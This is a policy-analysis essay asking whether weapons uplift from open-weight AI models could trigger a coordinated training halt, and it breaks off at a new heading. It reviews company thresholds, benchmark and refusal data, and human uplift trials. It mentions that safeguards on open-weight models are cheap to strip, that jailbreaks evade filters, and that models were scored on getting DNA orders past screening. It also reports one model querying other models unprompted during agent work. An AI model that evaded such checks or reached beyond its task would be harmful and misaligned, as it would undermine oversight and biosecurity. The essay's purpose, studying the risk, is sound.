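# Can weapons uplift already available in open-weight AI models anchor a coordinated training halt?

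## Weapons uplift, open-weight models and conditional training halts

A coordinated training halt is an agreement among several artificial intelligence developers, or several states, to stop training more capable models at the same time. The parties can stop at once or when an agreed condition, called the trigger, is met. One candidate trigger is evidence that an AI model gives people real help towards a biological or chemical weapon. It is appealing because nearly every state has renounced these weapons by treaty, and a model that helps strangers make them threatens all the parties alike. But some capable models are already public. Anyone can download and keep them, and several now score close to the best private models on tests of relevant knowledge. If some of this help is already available, it may be too late to use it as a trigger, or the existing danger may be the best reason to stop.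 Which of these follows depends a good deal on what counts as help and on what role the parties want the weapons danger to play in their agreement.

### Uplift as a comparison

Weapons uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to make or use a biological or chemical weapon. It can only be measured against a baseline, which is the set of resources an evaluator assumes the person has without the model being tested, such as the internet alone or the internet plus existing downloadable models.

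In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 300 people with undergraduate science degrees, split them into three groups of 100, and give them a harmless exercise that stands in for the difficult parts of weapons work. Ten people finish with the internet alone, 30 with the internet and the best downloadable model, and 36 with the internet and a new private model. Compared with the internet alone, the new model adds 26 successes per hundred people and multiplies the success rate by 3.6. Compared with the internet plus the downloadable model, it adds 6 and multiplies the rate by 1.2. A halt triggered at 20 extra successes per hundred would therefore take effect if the baseline were the internet alone, but not if the baseline included the downloadable model.

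The figure also depends on who gets the help and on what the exercise tests. If trained virologists finish the exercise 90 times in 100 unaided, a model can add at most 10 more successes per 100. A written test measures knowledge, but making a weapon also takes a laboratory and materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to these as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

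Evaluators can make unfair comparisons even when they are only comparing models with one another. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut a published biology score for GPT-6 Astra, its main model, from 61.6% to 59.2% because the outside evaluator, SecureBio, had tested Astra with web search on and the rival models with it off.

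### Open and closed models

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters, until the model behaves as its developer wants. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people send in questions and receive answers. Some models fall between the two, but what matters here is whether the weights are public.

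The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, monitor how people use it, cut off a user or shut the whole system down, as Zhang (2026) sets out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things. Users can copy the weights, share them, run them on their own hardware and train them further, and a malicious user can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Release is irreversible because the developer can take down its download page but cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. Any flaw discovered later stays in those copies, as does any capability that the developer's own tests missed.

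Two recent cases show how developers control closed models. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%, and OpenAI offers Rosalind only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and properly control their staff's access. OpenAI can therefore offer the same weights on different terms and revise those terms later. In the second case, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If those scientists had been running an open-weight model on their own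 hardware, its developer would have had no account to close and probably no way to notice them.

The restrictions on closed models can fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a thief who published a closed model's weights would make it an open-weight model.

### The developers' two rungs

Several AI companies have written weapons uplift into their voluntary safety policies. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares six of these policies as they stood in May 2025. Most contained a version of a threshold for significant help to people with limited scientific training, and some added a higher threshold for help to experts. The most detailed current wording of these thresholds is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

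| Rung | Threshold | Baseline in the threshold | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices, meaning people with some basic technical grounding in a relevant field, make biological or chemical threats that are already known | "Tools available in 2021" | Strong security during development, and strong safeguards against misuse before outside release |
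| OpenAI, Critical | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, linked to equipment, it carries out "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a regulated or novel threat with no human intervening | None | To "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or get, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, and security for the weights |
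| Anthropic, CB-2 | Ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits novel weapons, so that a well-funded team need not recruit a world-leading specialist | "The best AI models as of 2023" | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on detection and response |

CB-1 and CB-2 are labels from Anthropic's assessments of its models, and a chapter heading in Anthropic's risk report pairs "threat model 2" with novel weapons production. But companies do not separate their risk levels by novelty alone. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a known, regulated agent if the model can produce it unaided. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model could rank as Critical at Microsoft if it greatly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person working on a known weapon. Negotiators therefore could not take the word "Critical" from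 company policies and expect everyone to understand it the same way.

OpenAI and Anthropic already treat current models as having reached the lower capability threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions that several other Claude models have the same status. These are judgements from indirect evidence. On the hazardous-knowledge test, Rosalind answered 78.3% of questions correctly. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, which raised the score to 85.0%, above the 80% that it takes as a sign of High capability. Rosalind passed the corresponding mark on three of four such tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular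 abilities and do not fully examine the capacity to do biological harm.

Companies define uplift vaguely and measure it against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum conceded that they call uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without a shared idea of how much that is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, notes that a reader cannot tell whether the High threshold concerns a model that enables 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before modern chatbots, while Anthropic's is 2023, when early ones were available. In the Forum's survey, Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever was publicly available at the time of testing.

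Companies can also change a threshold by themselves. Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" those seeking novel weapons and now requires that it "functionally substitute" for rare experts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out. Anthropic (2026) presented the May 2026 revision as a way to track the relevant threat better, which it may well be. But substituting for an expert appears to be a more demanding test than helping someone significantly, so a halt whose trigger cited Anthropic's policy would have immediately become harder to trigger. OpenAI's policy may change too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way, though the April 2025 version was still in use at the end of October.

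Companies wrote most of these thresholds to decide when a model needs more testing or better safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends using the lower rung mainly for that. Only one row of the table, OpenAI's, includes a halt. OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level with the same consequence for cybersecurity, and the company placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on September 1, 2026. By late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it had released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT subscribers with the protections it had built for Astra. A Critical rating need not bring a lasting halt, because the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges good enough.

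Anthropic does not promise to halt at either threshold. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers companies a firmer template. Its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* lists help with chemical and biological weapons, for both non-specialists and experts, among its hazardous capabilities, and includes a section on halting development and deployment. However, the template is not binding, and a company that adopted it would still be halting without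 its competitors.

### Weapons assistance in international texts

Scientists and governments have also repeatedly warned of this danger in international statements. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully assist non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They wanted to identify thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe unless mitigated. China attended the summit but did not join the ministers' statement.

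At the same summit, sixteen companies made a stronger written pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But they kept the right to set those thresholds themselves, and Zhang notes that nobody yet knows whether companies would follow the resulting policies under pressure.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and former officials launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call names engineered pandemics among the dangers. One example of a red line in its explanatory notes is a ban on deploying systems that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction.

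In 2026 calls for a slower pace came from inside the industry, and weapons are much less prominent in them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. A second part followed on November 30. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists its five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable ones), and measures to control the pace of development. Self-improvement is the only capability on that list. Weapons uplift could still be a reason to stop training, since Amodei would let regulators block even internal training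 if they judged the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. But the company's reasons were the security of the weights and the model's alignment with human values, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's September appeal for international standards, covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, centred on self-improvement. It asked that the standards cover open as well as closed models, and any halt concerned with weapons would also need to cover both.

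These texts contain three kinds of restriction. A red line, such as those on the Beijing list, forbids an outcome or a capability but may not specify what happens when someone crosses it. A release condition, such as OpenAI's High rung, governs what a developer must do before other people can use a model. The deployment ban in the notes to the Global Call would also apply at release, so a company could obey it while training ever stronger models internally. A training halt stops developers from making those models. OpenAI's Critical clause is a halt, but it binds only OpenAI. The Seoul companies' promise not to develop certain models is closer to a collective halt, but each signatory measures its own models against its own threshold, and none has to stop because another has crossed a line.

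### Three senses of "anchor"

To say that weapons uplift could anchor a coordinated halt may mean any of three things, which the texts above do not separate.

Using uplift as an anchor may mean making it the condition that triggers the halt. The trigger has to be something that evaluators can detect and that can be absent one month and present the next. To define it, the parties need a test, a baseline and a threshold. Uplift that open-weight models already provide is an awkward trigger because it may have appeared before anyone signs the agreement.

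Uplift may instead be the harm that justifies the halt. This justification doesn't require a date or an exact level of uplift, but the parties must have grounds to think that people will be safer if training stops than if it continues. Existing uplift may be good evidence that AI can make such weapons easier to build, but halting the training of new models would not remove existing ones from the people who already have them.

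Uplift may instead be a point on which the parties can agree. Governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control, or about who should lead the field, may still all want to keep pathogens from terrorists. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, one that each side chooses because it expects the others to choose it. Everyone must be able to recognise it easily, but it need not be the gravest danger or the easiest to measure. The Beijing list is evidence that weapons assistance can serve as a focal point, though only modest evidence because its signatories were scientists, not governments.

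The reason for a halt, its trigger and the terms the parties agree on can all differ. In a fishing moratorium, the collapse of the stock is the reason and a survey count below some number is the trigger, but the fleets may agree on a boundary that has little to do with fish. Similarly, two governments could cite biological weapons as their reason for negotiating a halt but start it on a fixed date, or at a fixed amount of computing power, without measuring uplift.

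## What open-weight models can do in biology and chemistry, and whether it is uplift

If open-weight models already give enough help with biological or chemical weapons, a halt tied to weapons uplift would be triggered on the day the parties sign. The simplest trigger is an absolute one, met when uplift over a fixed baseline without AI, such as the internet alone, reaches a set level. Applying it requires measuring how much better people do with an open-weight model than with no model. Very few studies have done this, but many more have tested what the models know, and on several of those tests the best open-weight models now outscore human specialists.

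### What the models know

In November 2026 Reflection, an American AI company, published test results for its model Beam and twelve other open-weight models. Most of the thirteen come from four American companies (Reflection, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia) and four Chinese ones (Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba). The biology tests come mainly from SecureBio, but Reflection ran them itself, on its own model and its rivals'. The table gives results for Beam and two strong Chinese models, and the highest score among all thirteen.

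| Test | Human reference | Beam (Reflection, US) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Highest of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, questions answered correctly | 31% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.0%, Beam |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions answered correctly | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% | 50.5% | 56.4%, GLM-5.2 |
| WMDP-Chem, questions answered correctly | None (guessing gives 25%) | 62.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 78.2%, GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) |
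| BioTIER, high-risk requests refused | None | 64.6% | 35.9% or less | 35.9% or less | 77.1%, Muse Glimmer (Meta, US) |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Reflection used only the test's 107 text-only questions and left out the 172 with images, so the results do not show whether a model could help someone interpret what they see in the laboratory.

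Both tests give credit only for picking every correct statement on a list and no incorrect one. The virology questions have four to ten statements each, so random guessing would be right at most about one time in 16. The strict scoring also lowers the human scores, because an expert who knows most of an answer gets no credit, so the virologists' 21.1% understates how much they know. To make the comparison fairer to people, SecureBio gave the biologists who took the pathogen test only questions from their own specialisms, and their median score was still below 31%.

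The models' lead over the experts means much more than their ranking. With 100 questions, a score near 60% could easily have been five points higher or lower on another set of similar questions, and the five best models on the pathogen test are within one point of each other. The scores may be too low, because Reflection counted any refusal on these two tests as a wrong answer.

The models also do well in general biology. On 200 questions about routine molecular biology, Kimi K3 scored 59.3% and Beam 48.5%, where a score of 33% beats the median expert. Another test has 96 research problems that require written answers and knowledge few scientists have. Kimi K3 solved 47.9% of them and Beam 37.9%, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. A panel of three AI models marked the answers to these problems using experts' instructions.

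Reflection also gave the models software tools and tested them on two kinds of computer-based design task, each with ten DNA sequences. The first tested whether a model could plan the assembly of a given sequence, and eleven of the thirteen models succeeded on every sequence at least once in three attempts. The second tested whether a model could get a sequence past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%. Beam's score rose to 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence was counted. This matters for misuse because someone who can recognise a good answer can keep asking until one appears, although a novice may be unable to tell which answer is good. Nobody ordered any DNA or tried the plans in a laboratory, and ten sequences are too few to show much about how the models would do on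 others.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also warns that high scores may make a model appear more capable than it is if the test questions resemble text in its training data. Many questions have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones still was. Recent gains were concentrated in those harder tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. The high scores are therefore probably not just a result of easy questions, but they still only measure the answers a model can produce.

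### What the models refuse

A model that knows a dangerous answer may refuse to give it, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 requests. Of these, 249 concern the small amount of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, and 144 are harmless. A well-behaved model should refuse the 398 requests in the first two groups when an ordinary user makes them, and answer the rest.

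Only three of the thirteen models Reflection tested refused most of the high-risk requests: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Beam, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which refused 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. All three stricter models are American, but so is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the other ten, so the developer's country does not fully explain the difference. The stricter models still answered nearly all the harmless science requests. Beam answered 97.2% of them, and every other model answered at least 97.7%.

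BioTIER does not check whether an answer is right. A model that answers a dangerous request wrongly has failed to refuse, but it has not given much help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has a private set of sensitive biology questions, which it also graded for willingness and detail but not accuracy. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered more of these questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not otherwise test dangerous biological capability. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

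Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, and her colleagues found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy. The refusal rate of a model as released therefore doesn't show what a determined user can get from it. An evaluator deciding whether a trigger has been met should give refusals little weight. They may discourage a casual or unskilled user, but a trigger concerned with the most serious misuse has to allow for people who will work around them.

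Evaluators rarely test open-weight models with such people in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the worst case, including what a model could do after someone retrained it to cause harm. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checks for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals switched on. Published scores could therefore understate what some of these models can do, but only the missing tests would show by how much.

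### How far behind the closed models they are

Reflection compared open-weight models only with one another. To compare them with closed models, researchers estimate the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, put this lag at about 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. By 2025, Epoch's estimate had fallen to "several months", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Both estimates are for general capability rather than biology specifically.

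Evaluations of individual models give similar figures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. SaferAI compared models on biology as well as cybersecurity and placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web. Guerra describes the open-weight models her team tested as "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was already within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to Zhang.

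The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the kind of test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. All three are near the top of the scale, which makes them hard to tell apart. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack over many steps, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. An open-weight model can therefore match a closed one on scientific questions and still be much worse at a long task. If the same is true in biology, written tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they would be in guiding someone through months of laboratory work. No comparable test of long biological projects exists to confirm this.

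The British and American governments have also jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI later released under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, not biology or chemistry. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. This is more evidence of a gap in sustained work, but it is not a finding about biological weapons.

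### Whether novices do better in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of uplift so far. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, and had them attempt a series of laboratory procedures relevant to virology. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, against 6.6% in the group without it. According to Marshall and colleagues, the plans were registered in advance and the investigators did not know which participants had AI help, which are good precautions against researchers finding what they expect to find.

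The trial does not show that AI made people less likely to succeed. If the two groups were about the same size, the completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it correspond to four people and five people. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer successes per hundred people with AI to about 6 more. The result counts strongly against a large effect, such as the 20 extra successes per hundred in the hypothetical trigger described earlier. But it is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate, from 6.6% to around 12%. Whether an effect of that size met the trigger would depend on whether the parties had defined the trigger as a number of extra successes or as a multiple of the baseline rate.

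Marshall and colleagues also point out that there were signs of help with individual tasks and with intermediate progress, even though the overall result showed nothing. This is what one would expect when a procedure has several steps and all of them must succeed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for this situation when they model cyberattacks. The probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities for each step, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

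P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a laboratory procedure has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. If a model raised the chance at one step to 80%, the total would rise to only about 10.4%. In a group of 77 people, that would mean about eight successes instead of six, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect reliably. If the model raised the chance to 80% at every step, the total would be about 33%, and the trial very probably would have detected that. The results are therefore much more consistent with a model that helps a little, or helps a lot with only part of the work, than with one that helps a lot throughout.

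An evaluator could get a clearer answer by measuring progress on each step. But the parties might then halt training because novices got better at growing cells, even though almost none could finish the procedure. Measuring completion tracks the danger more closely, but it requires far more participants.

The trial is also dated, because it tested models from mid-2025. Even with a lag of several months, open-weight models should by now have overtaken the best models of that time, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 suggests that they did so by the middle of 2026. The trial therefore cannot rule out that current open-weight models help novices more than the models it tested. No laboratory trial of comparable design appears to have been published yet for models from 2026. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but ethics limit what researchers can ask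 participants to attempt, and such trials are expensive and so slow that new models may well appear faster than anyone can test them this way.

### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection did run a smaller, paper-based human trial. It recruited 20 people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help only from the model. Reflection chose this virus because scientists have already reconstructed it and described it in the literature, so the exercise tests help with a known threat, not a novel one. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far through the required sequence of stages the plan succeeded.

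The Beam group had a mean score of 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group had a mean of 6.6, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The difference comes almost entirely from one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

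Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material biological uplift, but the trial could not establish this because it had no group without AI. A group using only the internet might also have scored close to zero, which would mean the models added almost nothing. But if everyone in that group had scored exactly zero, while one person in ten with Kimi K3 got more than halfway to a good plan, that could be a serious effect. The trial does provide some evidence about whether Beam is more helpful than Kimi K3, which was its purpose, since Reflection used it as one input to its release decision. An absolute trigger, however, depends on how much a model helps compared with having no AI, which the trial could not measure.

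The score of 56 is also hard to interpret because the person may have been unusually able or persistent, or Kimi K3 may help a minority of people a great deal. Since only one person in ten scored this high, the true proportion who would do so could be anywhere from less than 1% to more than 40%. One such score would barely affect a trigger based on average or median scores, but a small number of successful people could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

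The exercise also tested only whether participants could write a plan, which is far short of making a weapon. The expert marked the plans, but nobody checked whether they would work, or whether participants could get materials or handle equipment. A score of zero is fairly good evidence that someone would fail in a laboratory, but a score of 56 is much weaker evidence that they would succeed.

### The argument that models already help

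In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that frontier models available in late 2024 could already give people meaningful help with developing biological weapons. They identified the elements someone would need to develop such a weapon successfully and examined whether models could guide a user through them. They also argued that a user could get a model's help by giving a plausible, innocent-sounding purpose, and that its guidance on one example could carry over to others. Together, these effects would allow more people to attempt complicated biological work.

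Their evidence is their own framework and exchanges with models. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can produce useful guidance, and it can pick up things that a multiple-choice test misses. But it does not compare people with and without the model, so it cannot show how much the guidance changes what people achieve. An expert knows what to ask a model and can recognise a good answer. Hong and colleagues tested people who lacked this knowledge, and few of them finished the work with or without a model.

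The two findings are compatible, because models may provide sound guidance that most novices cannot yet turn into laboratory results. Models may also help people with some laboratory experience more than complete beginners, who are more likely to fail because they lack manual skill. The developers' lower thresholds include people with some basic technical training, while Reflection recruited people with none, so its trial may have tested the group least able to benefit.

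Guerra, also at RAND, is more cautious than Brent and McKelvey about saying the danger is close. She describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In August 2026 she told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", referring to AI capabilities in biology in general. All three researchers agree that models can provide relevant information and that better safeguards are necessary.

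### The evidence on chemistry

Company policies and international statements usually mention chemical and biological weapons together, but almost all the evidence above concerns biology. For chemistry, Reflection relied mainly on WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 408 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on general chemical knowledge and topics connected with making and using chemical agents. The questions leave out information judged too sensitive to publish.

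The thirteen models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP-Chem, where guessing alone gives 25%. The test is not comparable to the biology tests, so the higher scores here do not show that the models are better at chemistry. A model that could answer 70% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 77.5%, the same as GLM-5.2. The results include no human reference score, so they do not show how the models compare with a chemist or even a chemistry student. The questions are also public, which increases the risk that they were in the models' training data. However, Reflection's method takes the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first, which may understate what some of the models can do.

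*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats performance on the wider WMDP test as only a proxy for hazardous capability. When developers have trained a model to forget dangerous knowledge, it argues, a lower score does not prove that the capability is gone. A high score also does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, because knowing which of four statements is true is very different from solving a practical problem that nobody has anticipated.

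Reflection also drew on an outside evaluation and concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models and remained at the level of publicly available science. Beam's 62.4% on WMDP-Chem gives this some support, although several other open-weight models scored much higher. BioTIER covers toxins, but it is a biology test and does not measure how models respond to requests about chemical weapons generally. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Reflection had people attempt a chemical task, so there is no human trial here from which to estimate, even roughly, the chemical uplift from an open-weight model.

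OpenAI's High threshold covers biological or chemical threats, so a model could reach it through biology alone. If negotiators copied that wording into a trigger, a halt could take effect without any evidence about chemistry. This may be acceptable, since either kind of weapon could justify a halt, but the parties should not describe the halt as a response to a demonstrated chemical danger. If they want chemistry to count separately, they will need a separate test for it, and no such test is public yet.

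### Whether an absolute trigger has been met

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for companies from expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year multiplied by the probability that one succeeds and by the harm a successful attack causes. Uplift is then the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. They also multiplied the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model and can be higher for open weights. They worked out illustrative numbers for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support a numerical threshold. The tests and trials above bear almost entirely on the probability of success and don't estimate how many more people would attempt an attack or how much harm would follow.

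Negotiators could still choose a threshold by judgement, as companies do. Whether open-weight models already meet the developers' lower threshold, which is helping people with limited training make known weapons, depends on the standard of proof negotiators adopt.

Companies apply a precautionary standard and accept indirect evidence, mostly from tests. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its High category and that Anthropic applied the corresponding protections to Claude Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in biology, the strongest open-weight models have probably reached a similar level since, and the same precautionary reasoning would place them in the lower tier too. This is an inference from the lag and the test scores, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made that classification. The classification also depends on whose threshold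 the parties adopt. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier warning level.

If the parties instead required a demonstrated improvement in what novices can do, open-weight models have not met the trigger. The laboratory trial, which tested models from mid-2025, found no significant difference in whether participants completed the work. Reflection's trial used current open-weight models but could not measure improvement over having no AI. For the same models and baseline, an absolute trigger could therefore already have been met under the companies' standard of proof but still be some way off under a stricter one. A trial comparing people who use current open-weight models, with refusals removed under secure conditions, to people who use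 only the internet would come closest to settling the matter. It would need to include people with some technical training and enough participants to detect a modest effect.

The upper rung is helping experts or helping with novel weapons, and the case that open-weight models have reached it is much weaker. The models beat biologists with doctorates on difficult research questions, so they know things many experts do not. But those questions have known solutions, so the results do not show that the models can design something new, and neither human trial involved experts or a novel threat. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold. If that is right, open-weight models that trail Opus 4.8 in biology have probably not reached it either. For chemistry, test scores alone cannot establish that open-weight models have reached either rung.

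## Marginal risk: judging a new model against those already available

An absolute trigger depends on how much a model helps someone who would otherwise have no AI. Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually estimate its marginal risk instead, which is the risk it adds to that of the models and other resources people can already get. A model that would have alarmed people in 2022 may have almost no marginal risk today, because somebody else has already published one like it. Negotiators who based a halt on marginal risk would be using a method that researchers and companies worked out for one developer's decision about one model.

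### Three baselines under one name

Let R(B) be the harm to expect over a given period when people have the resources in a baseline B. The marginal risk of a new model m is the difference that adding it makes:

marginal risk of m = R(B + m) − R(B)

People who use the term agree on the subtraction but define B differently. An absolute trigger uses the internet alone as the baseline. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 36 people in 100 finished the exercise with the new model, 26 more than with the internet alone but only 6 more than with the internet and the best existing open-weight model.

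Closed models are an awkward baseline because how much they help depends on whether their safeguards hold. Suppose a closed model would get 34 people through the exercise if it answered every question, but only 15 with its filters working. A new open-weight model that gets 36 people through would add 21 successes compared with the filtered model, but only 2 compared with the same model jailbroken. Anyone who argues that open weights add little to closed models is therefore assuming that jailbreaks are easy, or at least that the people of concern can find them.

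Strictly, the baseline should include everything people can get, so the most useful option largely determines it. Enlarging the baseline usually makes marginal risk smaller because one model can substitute for another, but models can also work together. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) mentions that Beam, when it had web access, began searching for other language models and sending them queries. This happened in general agent work, not biology, but separate tests of two models might still understate how much one that is good at organising long tasks adds when used with one that knows more biology.

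### Where the idea came from

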